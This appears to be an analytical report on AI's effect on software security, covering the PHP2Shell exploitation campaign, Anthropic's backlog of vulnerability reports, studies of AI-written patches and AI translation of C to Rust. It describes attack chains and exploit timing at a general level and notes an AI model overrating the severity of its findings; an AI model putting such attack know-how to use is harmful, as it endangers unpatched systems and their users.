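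### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites run on PHP. People who write PHP don't manage memory themselves, but the program that runs their code is written mostly in C. In October 2026, two flaws in that program, nicknamed PHP2Shell, caused widespread alarm because together they could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes one as memory corruption and the other as a use-after-free, so both are memory-safety flaws.

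PHP had contained several worrying bugs for more than a decade, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. Researchers found them in 2024, but they stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Calif then used AI to build working exploits and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the software. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, likewise reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem.

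On this account, AI mattered more for showing that people had wrongly dismissed the flaws than for finding them. Many old projects have a list of bugs that somebody once judged too hard to exploit. Those judgements assumed a human attacker with limited time, so maintainers may now have to review the lists again.

News of the flaws leaked before the fix came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October. OffSeq's decoy servers recorded attempts from nine addresses over about two days, but the decoys can't show whether an attack would have worked.

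Confirmed successes were much rarer. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a researcher at Perplexity saw attackers break into several decoys, and that CISA added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The security team Unit 42 linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise counted at least six successful exploitations.

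The most serious known case is a campaign against firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. Greig reports that the attackers, whom the security firm Dream believes to be Chinese, started with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet. They narrowed these to 240 in four countries and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of them, they only left a way to return. They went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. One of those two crashed and never came back online, a failure that can give an attacker away.

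PHP2Shell alone didn't give the attackers full control of a firewall, so they had to chain it with a flaw in the Linux kernel. The manufacturer, Palo Alto Networks, confirmed attacks on a small number of customers, according to *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026). Jones counts 25 affected devices, including servers that manage firewalls.

The feared wave of attacks on websites had not come by the end of October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported that more than 22.6 million systems were potentially exposed, but that no site running WordPress, a popular publishing system built on PHP, had been compromised. SentinelOne's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly in Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the lack of mass attacks to the complexity of the flaws. The analyst Sanabria noted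 in late October that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work, and that Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, had kept theirs private. A month after the attacks, Arghire (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*, still put the firewall campaign's total at 25 servers.

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of victims can't settle the question, because the alarm led many organisations to install the fix or take other precautions.

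The firewall campaign is the closest here to a confirmed case of a state using a flaw that AI had helped turn into an attack. Its exploit used the same basic idea as others, but Dream thinks the attackers developed their own version. Dream also found that they had installed Claude Code and used two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. This doesn't show how much of the exploit the AI tools wrote, and skilled people might have written it without them.

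Experts told Greig that most attacks through PHP2Shell would need an exploit tailored to the target. This protected websites in October, since few attackers could do the tailoring. But tailoring is slow, skilled work whose success is easy to test, and Heelan's agents did that sort of work for a few dozen dollars a run. The small number of attacks is decent evidence that cheap, general exploits didn't exist in October 2026, but much weaker evidence about what attackers will be able to do next year.

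### Attack data that would support the alarmed view

If Ptacek is right, attackers should start using new flaws against products that were never worth an expert's time, so the most telling change would be in what they target. If Google's count of zero-days in use rose from 90 to several hundred, with most of the increase in routers, printers and obscure business programs, that would be hard to explain unless exploits had become cheaper to develop. If the extra zero-days were in iPhones and Chrome, the cause might only be that governments were spending more.

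It also matters who the attackers are, because state-linked groups could afford experts long before 2026. If ordinary ransomware gangs regularly used new exploit chains, that would suggest the price had fallen below the break-even point for attacking small targets. CISA's list records whether ransomware gangs are known to have used a vulnerability, and in October the entry for PHP2Shell was marked "unknown".

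The number of exploited vulnerabilities would be more useful than their share of all recorded vulnerabilities. A rise in that share from 1.4% to 5% would support the alarmed view if total records kept growing, but might mean nothing if researchers had just stopped reporting minor flaws. Verizon's and Mandiant's percentages have a similar weakness, because exploitation's share of break-ins rises whenever better login security stops some password thieves. Investigators would need to publish how many break-ins used each route and how many they couldn't explain.

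For C and C++, they would also have to record which exploited vulnerabilities were memory-safety flaws. If attacks on memory-safety flaws tripled while attacks on logic flaws stayed level, owners of C code would have a strong reason to replace it, but if both tripled, changing languages would deal with only part of the problem.

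## Whether fixes can be written and installed fast enough

An exploit usually fails on a machine that already has the fix, however easy the exploit was to write. AI models now help defenders find flaws and draft fixes, but people still have to decide whether most fixes are right, and someone has to install them on every affected machine. By November 2026, maintainers of open-source software had received about 5,000 reports from Anthropic's models and patched roughly one in eight.

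### From report to installed fix

Suppose a maintainer receives a report that a program can read a fourth item from a list of three. Protecting users from the flaw then takes six steps.

| Step | What a model can do | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing it | Supply an input that triggers the crash | Reading the report and trying the input |
| Judging severity | Suggest a rating, often too high | Knowing whether strangers can reach that code |
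| Writing the fix | Draft a patch in minutes | Deciding where in the design the fix belongs |
| Reviewing | Run tests and look for similar mistakes | Approving the change |
| Releasing | Draft the public notice | Agreeing a date with everyone who ships the code |
| Installing | Very little | Updating each machine, unless it updates itself |

The security consultancy SRLabs argues that making vulnerabilities easier to find improves security only if people can quickly validate, prioritise and fix them, then release and adopt the fixes. Suppose finding a vulnerability takes 2 days, validating it 2, prioritising it 6, fixing it 10, releasing the fix 10 and adopting it 60. If AI models made the first three steps instant, the total would fall only from 90 days to 80.

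Models are surprisingly weak at the second step. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude far more often in April, but the contractors don't run the projects. A maintainer with fifty reports can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first if nearly all of them are high or critical.

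### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings in open-source software and hides the details of each one until its disclosure deadline passes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed as of 2 November, only 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. The remaining entries were 193 findings not yet reported, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates.

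Fixes don't seem to have stalled, although Garrity concluded that they had in VulnCheck's analysis. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched vulnerabilities on its dashboard on the same date, up from the 421 Garrity recorded there in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's figure is larger because it covers every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck used only the ledger's "fixed" label. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

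The backlog is real on Anthropic's figures too. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's count from May.

| Date | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of open reports tripled. Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the reports already open.

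That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of them won't need a security fix. Many of the reports were also new, since the ledger grew by 4,613 entries after early September.

A longer queue forms before maintainers are told about flaws. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate reports by 2 November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has many confirmed bugs it hasn't had the capacity to report.

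Waiting is risky because somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. In Garrity's September count, maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. The ledger had two entries marked as duplicates at that time, and more than 1,600 two months later. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws. If so, attackers and defenders with similar models probably find many of the same flaws too, which makes a quick fix more valuable. But the total doesn't show how many of the duplicates came from outsiders and how many from Anthropic's models reporting the same flaw twice.

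Anthropic hadn't answered a request for comment when Poireault's article came out on 11 November. The dashboard figures from 2 November are the latest Anthropic has published.

### One maintainer and 372 reports

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends vulnerability findings to maintainers who ask for them, with no human review first. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company couldn't validate findings quickly enough by hand.

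One of the first projects to sign up was radare2, a tool for studying programs without their source code. It has more than a million lines of code, and one person, who writes under the name pancake, maintains most of it as a hobby. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes an email containing 372 reports that arrived about two weeks after pancake applied. Each report included an input to reproduce the problem and a crash log, and most included a proposed patch. Pancake could test every report and spotted no false positives.

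The maintainer of radare2 had used fuzzers, static analysis and AddressSanitizer on it for years, and had already fixed everything that an OpenAI programme found earlier in 2026. As with Firefox, a later search found far more than people expected after an earlier one.

The project had promised in its rules to fix and disclose any known vulnerability within 24 hours, which was hopeless for 372 at once. NowSecure, which employs the maintainer, pancake, agreed to a couple of weeks of paid time for the work. With help from Claude Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. This is probably the best published example of how much models can speed up repair.

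But Anthropic's proposed patches often needed rework. Some didn't fix the underlying cause, some ignored design decisions that mattered to the fix, and some missed similar bugs nearby. Following up one report could turn up another four bugs, and the 372 reports grew into roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that need a broader redesign. Writing the public notices was so much work that pancake built a separate tool for it.

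Few maintainers could copy this, because it took someone who knew the whole program, an employer willing to pay, and access to several AI tools. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes most of the neglected libraries that people worry about.

The reports also vary in quality. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) describes 45 that Anthropic sent to curl. Of the 34 covered in VulnCheck's analysis, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. Curl's lead maintainer also credits Anthropic with finding a significant vulnerability, which the project fixed in October. According to KIberblick, curl now accepts reports of low and medium severity only as public issues because of an "avalanche"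 of reports from all sources. This saves time but lets anyone read about those flaws before curl has fixed them.

### Engineers between the model and the maintainer

OpenAI tried a different arrangement in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how paid engineers reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees it. They also write the patch and tests in the maintainer's preferred form. The maintainer still decides what goes into the software.

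Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists early results from more than 30 projects. The company's engineers had proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues in public. Maintainers had accepted 37 patches, and 19 of the issues were closed with a fix. The accepted patches included new tests and other improvements as well as security fixes, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 200 fixes to radare2. The main difference is that one maintainer did nearly all the tedious work at radare2, while in Patch the Planet it falls mostly on people whose job it is.

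This is much easier on volunteers but hard to extend. Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the first round, and Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points to $12.5 million in grants that AI and software companies gave in March to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws. At IFP's assumed $3,000 per fix, that would pay for about 4,200 fixes. That is nearly enough for Anthropic's open reports in November, but not for the tens of thousands of further candidates.

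Big companies can put more people on fixing bugs. Mozilla had over 100 developers working on the fixes leading up to Firefox 150. Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release had included over five times as many patches as usual, and The Next Web reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches.

### How often AI-written patches work

The backlog would matter less if maintainers could accept AI-written patches without much checking. Mierczuk and colleagues tested this for the password-manager company 1Password by giving GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious vulnerabilities, in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, and three other programs. Each had a known fix that changed several files, functions or code paths.

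Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explains in an interview that the vulnerabilities also had to be new, so that the models couldn't have memorised the fixes (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*).

For each vulnerability the researchers wrote nine versions of the instructions, some of them with wrong information about the cause. They also let the models work in three ways: writing a patch in one go, improving it with the help of an automatic check, or exploring freely. With 20 attempts at each combination, the two models made

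$$6 \times 2 \times 9 \times 3 \times 20 = 6{,}480$$

attempts. The researchers excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the revised results for the rest.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else important | 26.0% |
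| Fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% in the first row. With carefully checked, correct guidance, the share rose to 31%, so even a perfect report would have left most of the problem unsolved. With wrong guidance, the share fell to 15%.

Many of the failed patches closed one route to the flaw and missed others, or blocked the test input without removing the cause. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, text from a user could reach a component that would run it as instructions. Both models often tried to filter out dangerous characters, but the right fix was to replace the component with a restricted one, since an attacker may find a harmful input the filter misses. More than a third of the patches that did fix their vulnerability had a weakness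 of this kind.

The study has limits, some of which 1Password acknowledges. It used default settings and capped spending, which may have lowered the models' performance. The two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed the cases where the models' grades differed, so the percentages depend partly on the models' grading. At least three of the six programs use memory-safe languages, so the average is only a rough guide to memory-safety flaws.

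Each attempt at a patch, including its automatic check, cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other, so a clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11 on average. That excludes the work of telling the clean patch from the three or so bad ones. If IFP's figure of $3,000 per fix is even roughly right, writing the patch is now a tiny part of the total cost.

### Automatic patches that worked

The best-known success is CodeMender, an AI agent that Google DeepMind announced in October 2025. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, one of them with about 4.5 million lines of code. It uses fuzzers, static analysis and other tools to find the cause of a flaw and check that a patch doesn't break anything. It also added annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library written in C, so that the compiler would insert length checks. These checks block a whole group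 of errors at once.

This is consistent with 1Password's results. DeepMind's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a maintainer, and the 72 are those that passed. At a success rate of 26%, a system would need about 277 attempts to produce 72 clean patches, which would cost under $800 at 1Password's prices. Anyone with reviewers who can reliably identify good patches could therefore get useful work from a model that usually fails.

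The flaws also differ. Many memory errors, such as a missing length check, need a change in only one place and come with an input that crashes the program. A developer can check the patch by running that input again, as Meta (2025) points out for flaws that fuzzers find. An early Google system fixed only 15% of such crashes, but by DARPA's 2025 final, the teams could patch most of the planted flaws they found. 1Password picked flaws that are hard to fix, where no single test can show that every route to the flaw is closed.

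Even in a simple case, a patch can pass its test without fixing the bug. Suppose the test requests the fourth item in a list of three. A patch that rejects only position four will pass, but a request for position five will still read memory outside the list. A good reviewer would notice this in seconds, but might miss it when checking two hundred patches a week. Anthropic told 1Password that developers should check patches mainly by running them, and that with current models, experts should still make the final decision.

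OpenAI's system wrote patches for all 948 of its kernel flaws, so the number of patches waiting for final approval can grow quickly.

### What a published fix tells attackers

A fix shows where the flaw was. If the new version of a program checks a length that the old version didn't, an attacker can compare the two and learn which function to attack and roughly what input to send. With open-source software, attackers can often do this before the official release, because developers make the change in public. Keeping the description of the bug private helps less when a model can work out a change's purpose from the code. All 181 of Mythos Preview's working Firefox exploits targeted flaws that Mozilla had already fixed.

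Publishing a fix protects people who install it and endangers those who don't. AI seems to be making it more likely that someone else will independently find the same flaw. By Rescorla's reasoning, that favours publishing sooner.

Anthropic no longer believes that a flaw can stay private for months, as its old 90-day disclosure deadline assumed (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). From January 2027 it will disclose serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to the software's maintainers, and other flaws after 45. It will also release full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. Some serious reports have already passed the 90-day deadline, and maintainers have 30 more days before Anthropic publishes them (Zorz, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026).

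A deadline can make a company prioritize a fix, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to work on one. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports, and will include a patch where it can. The shorter deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as the ones radare2 received.

### Devices that owners update by hand or never

Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026). If that period starts when the fix is released, full technical details could be public for two of those months under Anthropic's new policy.

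Routers, printers and industrial controllers often take much longer to patch. Many contain copies of open-source libraries, so after a library releases a fix, the device's maker has to add it to its own software, test it and publish an update, which the owner then has to install. Anthropic's dashboard lists 13 CVEs in one such library, wolfSSL, which is popular with makers of small devices and handles encryption. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once wolfSSL releases the fix, and acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee wide installation.

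Suppose half of the remaining owners install a fix in every period of $h$ days. The share still unprotected after $t$ days is

$$U(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The values of $h$ below are invented.

| Product | Half have updated after | Unprotected if attacks start on day 10 | Unprotected if attacks start on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 3 days | 10% | 79% |
| Office server | 30 days | 79% | 98% |
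| Router updated by hand | 2 years | 99% | 99.9% |

Faster attacks make the most difference to the browser, because its users used to be protected before most attacks arrived. The router's owners never had that protection and relied on attackers not bothering with them, so exploits that take less effort to develop threaten them more than exploits that arrive sooner.

For infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, Anthropic will agree on a longer disclosure timetable with the vendor. The delay keeps Anthropic's report private for longer, but it can't stop another model from finding the same flaw. If the maker has gone out of business or the device can't accept updates, more time doesn't help. The owner can disconnect the device, put a barrier such as a firewall in front of it, replace it, or accept the risk.

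### Timing the fix against the attack

Counts of fixes can't show who is winning, because 600 fixes in software that updates itself may protect more people than 6,000 that nobody installs. It would be better to record two times for each vulnerability, both starting when a defender first finds it:

- $T_{fix}$, the days until 90% of affected machines have the fix
- $T_{attack}$, the days until the first attack

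The useful number is the share of vulnerabilities for which $T_{attack}$ is shorter than $T_{fix}$, with separate figures for browsers, servers and small devices.

The few known cases had mixed results. Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the fix came out, and they broke into most of the affected firewalls two or three days after its release. Defenders did better with a Firefox flaw that an OpenAI model found. Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest, and OpenAI says five of the six entries against Firefox were withdrawn as a result.

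VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's researchers this year and knows of attacks on only two. One of those two is the database flaw in Ghost, which is not a memory-safety flaw. Garrity thinks the low number of attacks undermines claims of danger. But two cases are too few to show that these flaws are attacked less often than vulnerabilities in general, for which the rate is 1.4%, and the count can't include flaws that are still private.

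Browser makers could publish $T_{fix}$ fairly easily, since their software checks for updates. Many device makers don't know which version their customers run, so researchers would have to estimate it by scanning the internet. The ledger could supply discovery dates, although Garrity complains that Anthropic's bulk updates make some of them misleading.

$T_{attack}$ is harder to measure because investigators miss attacks. As a substitute, a trusted laboratory could give a model each newly released fix and privately record how long the model takes to build a working exploit. If that takes hours and 90% of routers still lack the fix a year later, writing patches faster won't make those routers safe. If most browsers have the fix before the model builds an exploit, browser makers have a good reason to keep repairing their existing C++ code.

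## Whether C and C++ code can be replaced at a bearable cost

Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language would remove most of its memory-safety flaws without anyone having to find them first, though owners would still have to install the new version. For decades, rewriting almost any large C program cost too much. In 2026, AI models translated programs of more than 100,000 lines for a few thousand dollars, so most of the cost is now in checking the translation, getting people to use it, and maintaining it.

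### Ways to stop relying on repairs

An owner of C or C++ code can use a memory-safe language only for new code, rewrite the old code in one, or keep the old code and limit the harm it can do.

| Response | What it deals with | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write new code in Rust | Memory errors in code nobody has written yet | Every flaw in the old code | Training, and joining two languages |
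| Rewrite old code in Rust | Memory errors in the rewritten part | Logic flaws and translation mistakes | Checking, adoption and upkeep |
| Compile C with bounds checks | Access past the end of a list | Use-after-frees | Annotating the code, some speed |
| Compile C with Fil-C | Nearly all memory errors, by halting the program | Crashes and logic flaws | Speed, and recompiling every library |
| Sandbox a C library | Damage outside the library | The flaw itself | Delay on each call, and building the barrier |

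A bounds-checking compiler needs the length of each list, which C code usually doesn't record in a form the compiler can use. With an extension called -fbounds-safety, a programmer marks which variable holds a list's length, and the compiler adds the check that Rust would make. CodeMender added annotations of this kind to libwebp. Attackers had earlier used an overflow in that library to break into iPhones without any action by the victim, and Google DeepMind (2025) says these checks would have made the flaw unexploitable. But bounds checks don't stop use-after-frees, which made up half of the serious memory-safety flaws in Chromium's count.

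Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, guards against both out-of-bounds access and use of freed memory. It keeps a hidden record of the memory each pointer may access, and its garbage collector prevents a pointer to freed memory from reaching data stored there later. Many C programs need few changes, but some run several times slower, which may be acceptable for a command-line tool but not for a video decoder.

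Firefox confines some of its C libraries so that their code can access only its own block of memory. An attacker who exploits such a library still controls what it returns to the browser, so the browser has to check those results.

### Android's record with new code

Google mostly chose to write new Android code in Rust and leave the old code in place. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, and then below 20% in 2025. The drop in the number is better evidence than the drop in the share, because the share could have fallen just because people found more flaws of other kinds.

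By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, with one known memory-safety flaw. The flaw was in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and engineers caught it before release. Vander Stoep calculates a density of 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for Android's C and C++, a more than thousandfold reduction.

A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If flaws occur at random, finding one in 5 million lines is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.1 per million lines (the top of a 95% interval), which would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

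The comparison has two other weaknesses, which make the gap look wider than it is. Google (2022) reported the high density for "many" of Android's C and C++ components, such as those that handle media, which researchers search unusually hard. People have also had much longer to find flaws in the old code. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred, though.

About 4% of Android's Rust is unsafe Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they should have contained about 200 memory-safety flaws, and Google knew of one. (Unsafe Rust does go wrong elsewhere: Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes flaws in code that nearly every Rust program uses.)

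New Rust code also seems to take Google no more work than new C++. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google rolls back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Engineers may have chosen Rust for simpler jobs, which could explain some of the difference, but Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, and many of the engineers work in both languages.

*The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026) draws on experience with GNOME, a Linux desktop, to argue that even experienced developers can't reliably write secure code in C or C++, however hard they try. A team that can learn Rust now has little reason to start a new component in C.

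### Whether old code grows safer with age

Google's argument for leaving old code alone is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, so fewer remain. Google estimated that five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline continues at the same rate, the density after $t$ years is

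$$d(t) = d_0 \, e^{-t/2.5}$$

where $d_0$ is the density in new code. The number of flaws then halves about every 1.7 years. Code that starts with 1,000 flaws per million lines would have only 0.3 per million after 20 years, which is almost as good as Android's Rust.

AI models have found flaws in OpenBSD, Firefox and FFmpeg that had lasted 16 to 27 years, which counts against the formula. A few old flaws could survive even if the formula were right, so their number is a better test. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel confirmed 1,724 vulnerabilities in about 40 million lines, or 43 per million lines. Much of the kernel is recent, so most of these flaws may be too. But if a tenth of the kernel's lines are 20 years old, the formula predicts only one or two flaws in those lines. Someone with the full list of flaws could test this prediction by dating each one from the kernel's change history.

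Like the earlier estimate for OpenBSD, the formula covers only flaws that people could find at the time. Waiting does nothing to remove the rest:

$$d(t) = d_v \, e^{-t/2.5} + d_h$$

Here $d_v$ is the starting density of flaws that the existing tools can find, and $d_h$ is the density of flaws they can't. After 20 years, nearly all the remaining flaws are ones the existing tools can't find. A better tool then suddenly makes many of them easy to find.

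Code also becomes safer only if someone looks for its flaws and fixes them. Printer software that nobody has examined since 2008 has as many flaws as when it shipped.

Google's data still supports starting with new code, which has more flaws per line than old code. It gives much weaker support for leaving old code as it is, particularly when that code opens files from untrusted sources.

### How a model translates C into Rust

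A C function that receives a list of three numbers gets only the address where the list starts. The programmer may know how long the list is, which other parts of the program use it and which part will free its memory, but these details often aren't explicit in the code. Safe Rust requires this information, so a translator has to work it out from the rest of the code.

*ENCRUST* (2026) divides the AI translators into those that handle one function at a time and those that take on a whole project. IDEAS, a tool from Intel, builds up a whole project in small pieces. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe the process:

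1. Ordinary software sorts the program's functions and data structures, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
2. The model receives one piece of C, the relevant Rust written so far, and examples of C code that will use the piece.
3. The compiler rejects the translation if it contains any unsafe Rust, and the model tries again.
4. A small wrapper lets the remaining C code call the new Rust, so the half-translated program can run its tests.
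5. Once everything passes, the developer can remove the wrappers, which do need unsafe Rust.

On 80 test projects, each between 150 and 3,000 lines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 75 translations that passed all their tests. GPT-5.4 produced 70.

Arvinte and Cornelius also translated a much larger program without using its tests, to see whether a person could repair the result. It was a command-line tool built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. IDEAS split its roughly 112,000 lines into 4,600 pieces, at a cost of about 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total.

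The translation compiled and contained no unsafe Rust, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. In one place the model had compared two addresses instead of the contents stored there. It had also left several file functions as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted. After eight hours of a person's work and another $6.50 of model use, the command gave exactly the right output on Git's own code. That is impressively cheap, but it doesn't show that the other commands are correct.

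### Checking that the two programs agree

A translation is correct if everything the Rust program can do is something the C program could also have done:

$$\text{Beh}(\text{Rust}) \subseteq \text{Beh}(\text{C})$$

The rule applies in only one direction because of undefined behaviour. For example, if the C program reads past the end of a list, a Rust version that halts instead is still a correct translation.

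Tests check whether the rewrite behaves like the original only for the inputs somebody wrote down. Differential fuzzing generates more inputs, runs both programs on each one and compares the results. It works only if the C version still contains the code that matters. When the company Runtime Verification rewrote a small piece of the Linux kernel this way, it kept the original's separate steps for measuring data and copying it, because a known flaw lay between them.

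A mathematical proof that a C-to-Rust translation is correct can cover every input. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, had AI agents write the proofs and a separate program check them, so nobody had to trust the agents. The method proved 486 of 519 translations correct, found three wrong and left 30 undecided. Checking a translation cost $2.91 and took 23 minutes on average. The benchmark programs were small, and the real-world case study was a small image-compression library, so the method is still a long way from handling a browser.

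Most translators rely on weaker checks. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 translators and re-tested the 11 that had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form. All 11 had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total, 93 of them outright errors on ordinary inputs.

The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of those, the check had never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would reveal the mistake. In one case, a tool that should have printed the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines.

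Several of these translators date from 2024, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. But tests that use the wrong inputs can still miss the mistakes that remain. Hassnain's own tests caught between 20% and 91% of planted bugs, depending on the translator, so they probably missed some real ones too.

These were mistakes in behaviour, and Hassnain didn't test whether attackers could exploit them. At least one is worrying, because a translated text function ignored the length it was given and copied all five letters of "hello" when asked for one. In safe Rust this can't corrupt memory, but it could still reveal data that a programmer meant to withhold.

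### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF pictures, and announced the result in *Scaling Memory Safety*. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the details.

The library has only about 3,000 lines. The engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils used Google's Gemini model to translate it into Rust, keeping the original function names so that existing programs could use the new version. People still had to correct how the translation handled the ownership and lifetime of data, especially where Rust code interacted with C code.

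Gemini then repaired the code in rounds while Google compared the two versions. They decoded more than 30 million real GIF files, and the pictures had to match bit for bit. If 30 million randomly chosen files all match, then with 95% confidence fewer than

$$\frac{3}{30{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

of similar files would differ. This says little about the strange files that an attacker would build, so Google also fuzzed the two versions for six days with 200 million inputs.

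The fuzzing exposed two mistakes in the original C. The decompression code mishandled a rare case, and an earlier patch had introduced an out-of-bounds write, which outside researchers later reported. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2026-26740*, describes it as a buffer overflow that a remote attacker can use for denial of service. Red Hat's *Bug 2448830* (2026), the report for the Fedora version of Linux, was open for 73 days, from 18 March to 30 May, while Google's servers were already running the Rust version.

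The Rust version was about as fast as the C. Google could also stop decoding images in sandboxes, which shortened the slowest requests. Removing the sandboxes saves money, but it means relying more on any unsafe Rust left in the library being correct. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) stresses that such translations need continuing human oversight.

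giflib is among the best candidates for translation because the GIF format has barely changed since 1989, a machine can compare the output exactly, and there are millions of sample files. Other image and font libraries have many of the same advantages. *C++ отправляют на заслуженный отдых* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Chromium has built a common framework for gradually moving its image decoders to Rust.

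Keeping such libraries in C is expensive too. Chrome for Developers' *Memory safety for web fonts* says just keeping up with fuzzing reports on one font library, FreeType, took at least a quarter of an engineer's time.

### The Great Refactor and TRACTOR

The Great Refactor would do the same for libraries that no company like Google looks after. IFP wants a new non-profit to convert 100 million lines of code to Rust before 2030, for about $100 million over five years. The US government would pay $50 million to $75 million of that, and technology companies much of the rest. The non-profit would pick libraries that a lot of other software uses, with few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation.

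IFP argues that AI has made code so easy to translate that people now spend more time reviewing the translated code than translating it. IFP asks for public money because no single company has much reason to pay.

The budget leaves little time for that review. IFP expects to spend about 70% of the $100 million on expert staff. If each person costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), $70 million would pay for about 230 person-years, and each person would have to finish about 1,700 lines every working day. Nobody can carefully review unfamiliar code at that speed for years, so the plan depends on automatic checks, which Hassnain's results show can be poor.

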